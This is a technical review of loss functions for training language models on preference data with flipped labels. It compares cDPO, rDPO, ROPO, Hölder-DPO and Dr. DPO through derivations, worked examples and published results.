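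At the start of training, the losses differ only in the size of their gradients. Every pair has a weight of 0.5(1 − 2ε) under cDPO and the exact likelihood, and 0.5/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO. With ε = 0.4, these weights are 0.1 and 2.5, so rDPO starts with a gradient 25 times as large as cDPO's and 5 times as large as plain DPO's. Optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients and remove much of this difference. With other optimizers, a comparison at the same learning rate partly reflects the difference in step size.

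### Whether the exact likelihood is biased

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive the exact likelihood but reject both it and cDPO as biased. They argue first that the average loss on noisy labels does not equal the loss on clean labels, and second that flips change the log-odds of a preference. Shashidhar and colleagues repeat the second argument.

Both observations are correct, but minimizing the average loss under the exact likelihood still recovers the clean preference. Suppose a fraction q of raters prefer response A to response B. After labels are flipped at rate ε, A is the preferred response in a fraction (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) of them. If the model gives A a probability p of being preferred, the exact likelihood predicts a fraction (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). The average loss is lowest when the two fractions match, which for ε below ½ happens only at p = q. The log-odds should differ, because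 a prediction about a noisy label should be less confident than one about the preference behind it.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this result, in which each pair has its own flip rate. Both versions require the assumed flip rates to be correct and the model to be flexible enough to represent the true preferences.

cDPO does give biased estimates. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A and 10% of labels flip, so that 82% of the labels favor A. Given enough labels, plain DPO learns an 82% probability that a rater prefers A, cDPO learns 76%, and both rDPO and the exact likelihood learn 90%. All four still rank A above B. With uniform random flips and plenty of data, plain DPO gets the ranking right without correction, and rDPO mainly restores the size of the margins.

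Simulations by Luo and colleagues support this reading. They generated comparisons from a known preference vector, flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels at random, and measured how well each method recovered the vector. The relative error (the length of the error divided by the length of the true vector) was 0.632 for plain DPO, 0.406 for rDPO and 0.385 for the exact likelihood. But rDPO did not estimate the vector's direction any better than plain DPO. Both had an angle error of 0.383, and the exact likelihood's was only slightly lower, at 0.374.

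Discounting contradicted labels made a bigger difference when the flips affected only clear-cut comparisons. The angle error was then 0.150 for plain DPO, 0.147 for rDPO and 0.093 for the exact likelihood, not far from the 0.078 obtained with the correct labels. A strongly contradicted label is most likely to be an error under these conditions. The model also has the right form in a simulation, so a contradiction is better evidence of a flip than it would be with a language model.

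rDPO does have one practical advantage over the exact likelihood. Its loss is convex in the margin, whereas the exact loss levels off at −log ε for strongly contradicted labels, where gradient descent can stall.

### If the assumed flip rate is wrong

Let η be the true flip rate and ε the assumed one. For both rDPO and the exact likelihood, the probability learned from unlimited data is

p = ½ + (q − ½)(1 − 2η)/(1 − 2ε)

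If ε is too low, the correction is incomplete. With a true flip rate of 30% and an assumed rate of 10%, the model learns a 90% preference as 70%, which is still closer than the 66% it would learn with plain DPO.

If ε is too high, the formula can give a probability above 1. With a true rate of 10% and an assumed rate of 30%, it gives 130% for the same preference. No finite margin can produce that probability, so training keeps increasing the margin. This happens whenever more than a fraction 1 − ε of the labels on a comparison agree. Under the exact likelihood, the upward push on the margin fades as the margin grows, but under rDPO it approaches a positive constant. Overestimating the flip rate is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it, especially with rDPO.

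Luo and colleagues simulated data with no flipped labels and found a relative error of 0.162 for plain DPO, 0.311 for the exact likelihood and 0.445 for rDPO. They attribute the extra error to assuming a positive flip rate.

The available guidance on ε is inconsistent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends values from 0.05 to 0.2 as covering most real annotation noise, while Liang and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 40%. A developer can choose ε by trying several values on held-out data, but this only identifies a value that worked well with a particular model and training budget and doesn't measure the flip rate.

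### The original experiments

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on IMDb movie reviews, using GPT-2 Large to continue reviews from their first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for positive reviews. The team kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped each label with probability 0.4, and trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps.

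Plain DPO averaged a reward of 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with the flipped ones. On the flipped data, cDPO averaged 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. Plain DPO's rewards on the flipped data had a standard deviation of 0.32, which is about what we would expect if 88% of its reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0, so roughly one review in eight was probably negative.

The experiment suits rDPO unusually well. The flips are random, as the theory assumes, and one response in each pair is clearly better. Correct labels all favor positive sentiment, so training too strongly in that direction is unlikely to hurt the model's results. At this flip rate, rDPO's larger initial gradient may also explain part of its lead.

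The team applied the same corrections to separate reward models and then trained language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The average reward was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. Smoothing helped here, although it had hurt in DPO. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning exploits an overconfident reward model, so limiting the reward model's confidence helps apart from any correction for flipped labels.

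The second test used Anthropic-HH with no added flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rDPO with ε from 0.1 to 0.4, found that 0.1 worked best, and used that value for cDPO as well. Llama-2-13b-chat compared the smaller model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset, and GPT-4 did the same for the larger model. The numbers are improvements in win rate over the model before preference training.

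| Model | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7b | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

rDPO comes first with both models, by a modest amount. It was also the only method for which the team tuned ε, and the results have no error bars.

### Later tests of cDPO and rDPO

Luo and colleagues, who propose a competing method, gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate in their October 2026 experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons after randomly flipping some of the labels. A reward model compared the answers with those of plain DPO trained on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. Each number is an average over three training runs.

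| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

The order is the same as in the original experiments and fits the theory, in which flips shrink the margins that plain DPO learns, cDPO shrinks them further, and rDPO enlarges them again. But even with the correct ε, rDPO recovers only part of the performance lost to flipped labels. Its guarantee holds on average over many flips, so a model trained on a finite dataset can still learn from individual wrong labels.

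Randomly flipped labels do not always produce this order. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. Performance declined more slowly with cDPO and rDPO than with plain DPO, but it still fell considerably at the higher flip rates.

The assumption of a uniform flip rate does not hold in the experiments by Xu, Ye and colleagues. They used a model to compute each pair's flip probability from features such as response length, and reversed the label when that probability reached 0.8, so flips were concentrated in certain kinds of pairs. The last column of the table shows their method, FA-DPO, which uses the exact likelihood but learns a separate flip rate for each pair. Win rates are against the model before preference training. HH_Golden is a variant of Anthropic-HH in which chosen and rejected responses are easier to tell apart.

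| Model and data | Labels flipped | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 56.4% | 66.1% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 64.4% | 67.1% | 57.8% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 20% | 30.0% | 62.3% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 26.9% | 49.1% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 59.8% | 65.1% |
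| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 45.8% | 47.8% | 44.8% | 61.4% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 36.7% | 59.0% |

Here cDPO beats rDPO in six of the eight comparisons, and rDPO beats plain DPO in only three. This is probably because rDPO needs the correct labels on similar pairs to outweigh the flipped ones. If most labels on a certain kind of pair are wrong, rDPO trains the model more strongly toward the wrong responses than plain DPO does, while cDPO trains it less strongly.

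The win rates are not very precise, though. Plain DPO's win rate with Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback rises from 56.4% to 64.4% as flips increase from 20% to 40%, even though its accuracy at ranking clean test pairs falls from 58.6% to 51.9%. cDPO also looks worse on accuracy than on win rate. At 40% flips, its accuracy is 53.9%, compared with 47.7% for rDPO and 70.8% for FA-DPO.

FA-DPO's advantage comes from using more information about the noise. Xu, Ye and colleagues had it predict flips only from response lengths, to imitate an imperfect understanding of how errors arise. But length was one of the features that determined the flips, so it helped predict them in a way that it may not for real annotation errors.

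## ROPO: lowering the weight of contradicted labels and filtering them out

The exact likelihood gives less weight to labels that the model contradicts, but it keeps every pair in training and requires the developer to assume a flip rate. ROPO (robust preference optimization), by Liang and colleagues, also gives contradicted labels less weight, and it removes the pairs with the highest losses. The developer chooses ρ, the share of pairs to remove, instead of a flip rate.

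### Choosing the weights by minimization

Each of the N pairs gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to (1 − ρ)N, rounded down to a whole number. ROPO looks for the model parameters and the weights that together minimize

(1/N) Σ wᵢlᵢ

where lᵢ is the loss of pair i. Without the fixed sum, the best weights would all be zero.

Liang and colleagues prove that the best weights are all 0 or 1, with the zeros on the pairs with the highest losses. If one of the low-loss pairs had a weight below 1, some pair with a higher loss would have a weight above 0, because the sum of the weights is fixed. Moving weight from that pair to the low-loss pair would lower the total weighted loss.

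ROPO trains the model with the pair weights fixed, then ranks the pairs by loss, drops those with the highest loss, and repeats. Neither training nor filtering can raise the objective, which is never negative, so its value converges. That does not guarantee a good selection, because a dropped pair no longer influences the model and its loss tends to stay high. It returns only if training on other pairs improves its rank.

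Minimizing over the weights is an optimistic choice. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to one, the constraint limits each pair to 1/(1 − ρ) times an equal share. The distributions that satisfy it form an ambiguity set, and ROPO trains on the one with the smallest loss. An adversary would choose the one with the largest loss, which drops the easiest pairs and averages the rest. In finance, this objective is called conditional value at risk. In the four-pair example, the average DPO loss is 0.80 with equal weights. If one pair is dropped, ROPO drops the pair at −2, which lowers the average to 0.35, while the adversary drops the pair at +3, which raises it to 1.04.

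### The added term in the loss

For the training step, Liang and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss:

L_ROPO(m) = 4α/(1 + α)² × [L(m) + α σ(−m)]

The added term, σ(−m), is the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the label. It never exceeds 1, however badly the model fits the pair. The number α sets its strength, and Liang and colleagues use α = 14 in their main experiments. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient weight

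4α/(1 + α)² × s × (1 + α σ(m))

in which the factor in front makes the highest possible weight exactly 1. The last column of the table shows each pair's share after ROPO has dropped the pair with the highest loss.

| Margin m | Share under plain DPO | ROPO weight, α = 14 | Share under ROPO | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3% | 0.17 | 7% | 9% |
| +1 | 16% | 0.75 | 30% | 39% |
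| 0 | 29% | 1.00 | 40% | 52% |
| −2 | 52% | 0.59 | 23% | 0% |

Even before filtering, the share of the pair at a margin of −2 falls from 52% to 23%. The weight peaks at a margin of about −0.14, so the most influential pairs are those on which the model is nearly undecided, including the ambiguous ones. Liang and colleagues say the loss suppresses the gradients of samples with "high uncertainty", by which they mean samples whose labels the model contradicts, not those on which it is undecided.

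For strongly contradicted labels, the weight levels off at about 0.25. If the last pair's margin were −10, its share would be 11% under ROPO and 55% under plain DPO. The loss alone still leaves a flipped label with some influence, which the filter has to remove.

### Why the added term favors certainty

Suppose that a fraction q of the labels on a comparison, including any flipped ones, favor response A, and that the model gives A a probability p of being preferred. The average of the added term is then

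q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q − (2q − 1)p

This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. The best p is 1 if q is above ½ and 0 if q is below ½. The DPO loss is curved, with its minimum at p = q. Random flips at a rate below 50% shrink a majority but never turn it into a minority, so with enough labels the added term has the same optimum on noisy data as on clean data.

The added term tolerates noise, but in doing so it discards all information about how strong a preference is. A response that 51% of raters prefer gets the same probability as one that 99% prefer. When raters are almost evenly split and similar pairs have only a few labels, the majority is largely a matter of chance, yet the added term still pushes the model toward certainty.

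The DPO term in the loss keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Setting the average gradient of the full loss to zero gives

p − q = αp(1 − p)(2q − 1)

At α = 14, a 60% preference becomes 88% and a 90% preference becomes 99%, so ROPO overstates preferences even on clean labels. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly because its softer probabilities might help avoid discrimination against minorities. They also found that a smaller α worked better for dialogue and a larger one for summarization, which they consider a more objective task. This fits the algebra, since certainty does less harm when one answer is clearly right.

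### Replacing the discarded pairs

Dropping a pair also drops its prompt. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which the filter might remove because the pair is mislabeled. ROPO recovers such prompts through rejection sampling. The model writes three new responses to each discarded prompt, and ROPO pairs each new response with each of the two original ones, always labeling the original as preferred. It then adds the pair with the lowest loss of the six to the training data.

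The new pairs do not depend on the original label, so flipped labels cannot corrupt them directly. However, they rest on the assumption that both original responses are better than anything the model writes, which is doubtful when both are bad. Choosing the candidate with the lowest loss is also optimistic, because it adds the one the model already fits best.

### Win rates with flipped labels

Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on two dialogue datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. Before training, they randomly flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, or, for TL;DR, with the preferred summaries in the dataset.

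| Model and data | DPO, 0% | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | ROPO, 0% | ROPO, 20% | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Mistral, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 75.4% | 76.3% | 74.0% |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 66.7% |
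| Llama, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% | 55.9% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama, TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

ROPO beat DPO, cDPO and rDPO in all 18 comparisons. With 40% of labels flipped, it lost at most about 3 points, while DPO lost up to 22. The team tuned the flip rate that cDPO and rDPO assume separately for each dataset and noise level but chose ROPO's settings on data without added flips, so the tuning did not favor ROPO. The cDPO results need some caution because the formula in the paper's appendix gives the larger weight to the reversed label. This is probably a misprint, since a model trained that way would learn to prefer the rejected responses.

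Label noise alone doesn't easily explain the largest gains. On TL;DR, ROPO leads DPO by 16 and 22 points before any labels are flipped, and Llama does slightly better with 40% flips than with none. Liang and colleagues take ROPO's lead on unflipped data as a sign of considerable noise in the original labels. The resampled pairs could also explain it, because they teach the model to prefer the dataset's writing to its own regardless of the labels.

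An ablation that adds ROPO's parts one at a time could distinguish between these explanations, but Liang and colleagues report one only for Mistral on UltraFeedback.

| Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| ROPO loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| ROPO loss, filter and resampling | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

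With 40% of labels flipped, the ROPO loss adds 3.7 points and the filter adds 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call the filter the most effective part. Resampling adds 1.6 points when no labels are flipped and slightly lowers the score at 40%. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 88% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the effects of the filter and resampling are too small to be sure of. The DPO result without flips comes from another team's published model, so the apparent drop in score from using the ROPO loss on unflipped data is also uncertain.

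These experiments cover only random flips. In the 2025 conference version, Liang and colleagues add four other kinds of noise, which they describe as practical, and report that ROPO outperforms all the baselines on these too.

### High loss as a sign of a flipped label

The filter helps only if flipped labels have higher losses than correct ones during training. Liang and colleagues tested this with Llama on TL;DR by examining the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. About 34% of these had flipped labels after training with the DPO loss, compared with 60% after training with ROPO.

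Interpreting these percentages requires knowing how many labels the team flipped, which they do not state for this test. All their experiments flip either 20% or 40%. At 40%, a random sample would contain more flipped labels than the 34% found with DPO, which is implausible for random flips, so the rate was probably 20%. In that case, the ROPO filter catches 60% of the flipped labels, discards 10% of the correct ones, and leaves a dataset with a flip rate of 10%. Filtering with the DPO-trained model would catch 34%, discard 16.5% of the correct labels, and leave a flip rate of 16.5%. The correct labels that either filter discards belong to the pairs the model fits worst, such as those from a rare kind of user.

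ROPO's better detection must come from how training changes the margins, not from how it measures loss. Both losses fall as the margin rises, so for any given model they rank the pairs in the same order and the filter drops the same ones.

The earlier example with 30% flips and a 60% preference shows how this can happen. In that example, DPO left room for errors of only 4 percentage points in the model's estimates. With the full ROPO loss at α = 14, the equation above gives correct labels a probability of 75% and flipped ones 25%, which leaves room for errors of up to 25 points. With the added term alone, the probabilities would be 100% and 0%, which would leave room for errors of up to 50 points. This exaggeration of the preference makes flipped labels easier to find, but it also makes ROPO unreliable on close calls.

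Liang and colleagues also report that, under DPO, the losses of flipped and correct labels move closer together between the first and second epochs (passes through the data). Memorization is a likely reason. A model first learns patterns that many pairs share, and flipped labels keep higher losses because random flips go against those patterns. On later passes, the model can memorize individual pairs. DPO gives flipped labels the largest gradient weights, so the model memorizes them faster and their losses fall toward those of correct labels.

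The win rates on TL;DR fit this explanation. With 20% of the labels flipped, Mistral's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, while under ROPO it rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. But part of the narrowing may come from how the team measured the losses. For the second epoch, they used the model from the end of the first as the reference model. This resets all the margins to zero, so the measurement leaves out any separation from the first epoch.

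### Hölder-DPO: removing the influence of extreme pairs

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that a flipped label's influence should fall to zero, not just stay limited, as the model contradicts the label more strongly. Statisticians call such an estimator redescending, because a data point's influence first rises and then falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme.

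Their method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with powers of the label's probability. With p = σ(m) and a setting γ, the loss for one pair is

γp^(1+γ) − (1 + γ)p^γ

and the gradient weight is γ(1 + γ)p^γ s². For a strongly contradicted label, p approaches zero, and so does the weight. At the default setting, γ = 2, the shares in the four-pair example are 2%, 34%, 55% and 10%, from the pair at +3 to the pair at −2. If the last margin were −10, that pair's share would be about 0.000002%.

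Fujisawa and colleagues prove that five earlier losses, including DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, are not redescending, and they present Hölder-DPO as the first alignment loss that is. But the exact likelihood is also redescending, and so is ROPO's added term on its own. The full ROPO loss is not redescending, only because it also includes the DPO term.

At its default setting of γ = 2, Hölder-DPO also resembles ROPO's added term in that the losses for a label and its reverse have a constant sum. Hölder-DPO's loss for a label is then 2p³ − 3p², which gives a sum of −1, while the sum for ROPO's added term is 1. When the sum is constant, random flips shrink the average gradient without changing its direction, so training favors the majority label however small the majority is. Hölder-DPO at this setting therefore also pushes preference probabilities toward 0 or 1.

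The redescending property protects only against flipped labels to which a well-trained model would give a very low probability. Fujisawa and colleagues extend their argument to large numbers of flips by assuming that this probability is nearly zero when raised to the power γ. Suppose γ is 2. If 95% of raters prefer the better response, a flipped label has a probability of 0.05, and its square is 0.0025. If only 60% do, the probability is 0.4 and its square is 0.16, compared with 0.36 for a correct label, so the assumption fails.

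### Estimating the flip rate from the model's own probabilities

Hölder-DPO also provides an estimate of the flip rate, which determines how many of the least probable labels to flag as wrong. The published estimator can be simplified to

1 − mean(p) × mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ))

where each mean is taken over all the training pairs. If the trained model gives correct labels a probability of 1 and flipped ones 0, this equals the true flip rate. In the four-pair example it gives 29%, so the algorithm would flag one pair, the one at −2.

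But any spread in the label probabilities raises the estimate above zero. Suppose no labels are flipped, half the pairs are clear with a label probability of 95%, and the other half are ambiguous with a label probability of 50%. At γ = 2, the formula gives a flip rate of 15%. A mixture of easy and ambiguous pairs can therefore produce the same estimate as a dataset with flipped labels.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested the estimate on the IMDb task that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had used for rDPO. With 40% of labels flipped, the results depended on γ.

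| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

At γ = 2, nearly all the labels the filter flagged were wrong, but it caught only about 55% of the flipped labels. At γ = 6, it caught 86% and the estimated flip rate was almost exact, but a developer who did not know the true rate would have no reason to choose 6. Hölder-DPO also earned higher rewards than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO in this experiment. However, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had reported 0.99 for rDPO at the same flip rate, above every Hölder-DPO score in the table, so the ranking may depend on the training setup.

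Detection of randomly flipped labels was nearly perfect on Golden HH, the cleaned-up variant of Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 wrote many of the preferred responses there, so a model may only need to recognize GPT-4's style to find the flipped labels. Fujisawa and colleagues also compared win rates on OASST1, a set of multilingual conversations, with 40% of the labels flipped. With Ministral-8B, the win rates were 63.1% for Hölder-DPO, 58.0% for DPO and 57.4% for rDPO. With the larger NeMo-12B, they were 64.7%, 60.2% and 59.9%.

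On Anthropic-HH without added flips, the estimated flip rate was about 25%. When Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the flagged pairs, they found many prompts that a model should refuse, with two responses that both gave the requested information. Such pairs have no good answer to prefer, so the 25% does not measure how many labels were flipped. Removing the flagged pairs still raised the win rate of every method they tried, and plain DPO trained on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. This is good evidence that the flagged pairs made training worse on that dataset.

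Filtering either keeps or drops each pair, even when the evidence is weak. *RE-PO*, a 2026 method, instead estimates the probability that each label is correct and uses it as the pair's weight. It alternates between updating these estimates and updating the model, much as ROPO alternates between filtering and training. RE-PO is guaranteed to recover how reliable the annotators are only if the model is perfectly calibrated, which is hard to reconcile with a loss that exaggerates preferences.

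## Dr. DPO: a robust objective that favors the pairs already fitted

Dr. DPO ("distributionally robustifying DPO") keeps every pair and gives it a weight that falls smoothly as its loss rises, whereas ROPO drops the pairs with the highest loss. The method adds one line to the DPO code and needs no estimate of the flip rate. Wu and colleagues released the first version of the paper in July 2024 and a revised one in April 2025.

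Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. Pointwise noise is low-quality text, which in their experiments enters during supervised fine-tuning and so affects DPO through the reference model. Pairwise noise consists of flipped labels. They argue that plain DPO can cope with pointwise noise if β is small enough, and they designed Dr. DPO for flipped labels. The abstract of the conference version describes the method as "optimizing against worst-case pairwise scenarios", but the objective in the equations does the opposite and uses the most favorable reweighting of the pairs.

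### Maximizing the likelihood instead of the loss

The paper's background section defines distributionally robust optimization in the usual way, as training on the distribution in the ambiguity set with the largest expected loss. Equation 11, the Dr. DPO objective, also takes a maximum over an ambiguity set, but it maximizes the expected value of the log-likelihood h = log σ(m), which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. It therefore selects the distribution with the smallest expected loss.

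The weights follow from the same calculation as KLDPO's, with h in place of the loss:

pᵢ = exp(hᵢ/β′) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ/β′)

Since h is the logarithm of σ(m), each weight is proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′), a power of the probability that the model gives to the label. The temperature β′ is separate from DPO's β.

To get the loss, let Z be the average of exp(h/β′) over the n training pairs. The adversary's penalized objective is Σ pᵢhᵢ − β′ Σ pᵢ log(npᵢ). With the weights above, log(npᵢ) equals hᵢ/β′ − log Z, so the terms in hᵢ cancel and β′ log Z remains. The model should make this as large as possible, which means minimizing

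L_Dr = −β′ log E[exp(log σ(m)/β′)]

where E is the average over the training pairs.

KLDPO's weights are proportional to exp(l/τ), where l is the loss. Replacing τ with −β′ gives Dr. DPO's weights, exp(−l/β′). The same substitution turns KLDPO's objective at a fixed temperature, τ log E[exp(l/τ)], into L_Dr. Xu and colleagues name Dr. DPO as the work most closely related to KLDPO, but say that Dr. DPO is meant for noisy labels and KLDPO for preference shift. They do not mention that KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with high loss, while Dr. DPO gives more to pairs with low loss.

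The proof in the appendix is inconsistent about the sign of the exponent in the weights. It adds the KL divergence penalty with a plus sign, although the step is a maximization. Setting the derivative to zero then gives weights proportional to exp(−h/β′), which are KLDPO's, but the proof gives exp(h/β′) instead. Equation 11, the final loss and the published pseudocode all agree with exp(h/β′), so Wu and colleagues tested the optimistic version.

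Wu and colleagues do address the choice of criterion. Comparing DPO with robust optimization, they write that the quantity to maximize is "traditionally a loss, but varies in different applications". Their analysis of plain DPO also replaces the loss with reward. RLHF looks near the reference model for the policy with the highest reward, and they interpret this as protection against a worst-case distribution. But this is a search for the best case, even if it is useful when the reference model is poor.

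*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyzes an adversary that can change, within a limit, the estimated probability that raters prefer response A to response B. If the model favors B, the adversary raises the probability of A. Suppose that 60% of the labels favor A and the model gives A only a 30% chance. KLDPO at τ = 1 raises the share of weight on labels for A from 60% to 78%. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 lowers that share to 39%, because it puts more weight on labels that the model already rates as more likely.

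### How the weights change

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy example of two pairs. Dr. DPO gives nearly all the weight to the pair that the model fits better, though they call the result a worst-case distribution. The same happens with the first and last pairs of the four-pair example, at +3 and −2. With equal weights, their average loss is 1.09. Dr. DPO at β′ = 0.5 gives 98.5% of the weight to the pair at +3, which lowers the average to 0.08. KLDPO at τ = 0.5 gives 98.5% to the pair at −2, which raises the average to 2.09.

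These percentages leave out the weighting already in the DPO gradient. Differentiating L_Dr gives a full gradient weight proportional to

σ(m)^(1/β′) × σ(−m)

The paper annotates the second factor as boosting mismatched pairs and the first as reducing the impact of incorrect ones. The two factors pull in opposite directions on the same pairs, and β′ determines where the balance lies. Writing p for σ(m), the product p^(1/β′)(1 − p) has a derivative of zero when (1 − p)/β′ = p, so the weight peaks at

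σ(m) = 1/(1 + β′)

This corresponds to a margin of −log β′. At the default, β′ = 1, pairs with a margin of zero have the most influence. At β′ = 0.5 the peak moves to +0.69, among pairs the model already ranks correctly, and at β′ = 2 it moves to −0.69.

| Margin m | Share under plain DPO | Optimistic probability, β′ = 1 | Share under Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Share under Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Share under Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 |
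|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3% | 41% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| +1 | 16% | 32% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| 0 | 29% | 22% | 38% | 42% | 39% |
| −2 | 52% | 5% | 33% | 18% | 4% |

Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 lowers the worst-fitted pair's share from 52% to about 18%, whereas KLDPO at τ = 1 raises it to 84%. If that pair's margin were −10, its share under Dr. DPO would be about 0.01%. By this formula, the weight of extreme pairs returns to zero as long as the same average also includes better-fitted ones, although Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses that are not redescending.

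A single pair is less likely to dominate training under Dr. DPO than under KLDPO. KLDPO's weights can grow without limit because they rise with the loss, which has no upper bound. Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs with lower loss, and its weights are capped because the loss cannot fall below zero. At β′ = 1, even a perfectly fitted pair gets only twice the weight of a pair with a margin of zero, and its gradient is close to zero. As β′ becomes very large, the weights become nearly equal and Dr. DPO approaches plain DPO.

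### What the theorem bounds

The Dr. DPO paper contains a theoretical guarantee, Theorem 4.2, although Xu and colleagues write that the method has none. Under the theorem as stated, the loss on any distribution in the KL ball is, with high probability, at most the Dr. DPO loss on N training pairs plus an error term that shrinks as N grows. Such a bound would justify the worst-case language, because a low training loss would then ensure a low loss on every nearby distribution.

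The Donsker-Varadhan inequality, a standard result about the KL divergence, provides a check. For the training distribution O, any other distribution O′ and any temperature β′,

E_O′[h] ≤ β′ log E_O[exp(h/β′)] + β′ D(O′, O)

Here D is the KL divergence. Reversing the signs turns the log-likelihood h into the loss l:

E_O′[l] ≥ L_Dr − β′ D(O′, O)

The inequality gives a lower bound on the loss under every distribution. It shows how well the model could do under a favorable reweighting, but does not limit how badly it could do under an unfavorable one. The two sides are equal only for the optimistic distribution that Dr. DPO uses.

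In the four-pair example at β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is 0.55. The average loss is 0.38 under the optimistic weights, 0.80 under equal weights and 1.54 under KLDPO's weights at τ = 1. Equal weights give the training distribution, which belongs to every ambiguity set because its divergence from itself is zero. Its average loss exceeds the Dr. DPO loss, so the claimed upper bound fails even when the data do not change, and a larger N does not fix this. The bound does hold for the optimistic distribution and for others that put more weight on low-loss pairs.

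The mismatch comes from the proof in Appendix B.4, where the symbol for the loss on O′ stands for the expected log-likelihood and the Dr. DPO loss appears without its minus sign. The bound does hold for every distribution in the ball, but it is an upper bound on the log-likelihood and therefore a lower bound on the loss.

The proof has two smaller problems. First, it omits a term equal to β′ times the radius, so the optimistic distribution's log-likelihood of −0.38 exceeds its supposed maximum of −0.55. Second, the allowance for sampling error contains the factor b, the upper limit of h. Since h is the logarithm of a probability, b cannot be positive, so the allowance is zero or negative. Restoring the missing term and replacing b with the largest absolute value of h could correct these problems, but the inequality would still run in the same direction.

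### The same optimum as ROPO's added term

Dr. DPO has a sounder guarantee at its default setting. At β′ = 1 the exponential cancels the logarithm and the loss becomes

L_Dr = −log E[σ(m)]

The negative logarithm falls as its argument rises, so minimizing this loss maximizes the average of σ(m). Since σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m), this also minimizes the average of σ(−m), which is ROPO's added term. Over the full dataset, the two objectives therefore have the same minimizers for any model. Their gradients point in the same direction, and Dr. DPO's is larger by a factor of 1/E[σ(m)].

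Liang and colleagues require a loss to be noise-tolerant, meaning that flipped labels should not greatly affect training. They prove that plain DPO fails this test, since flips at rate ε move its best probability by 2ε times the distance between the true preference and 50%. With 40% flips, a 90% preference shrinks to 58%. For Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, random flips change the expected value of σ(m) to

(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(m)

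For any ε below ½, the model that maximizes the right-hand side also maximizes the clean average. Unlike rDPO, this doesn't require the developer to know ε. The guarantee holds only if every pair is equally likely to be flipped, and it doesn't extend to users whose preferences differ from those in the data.

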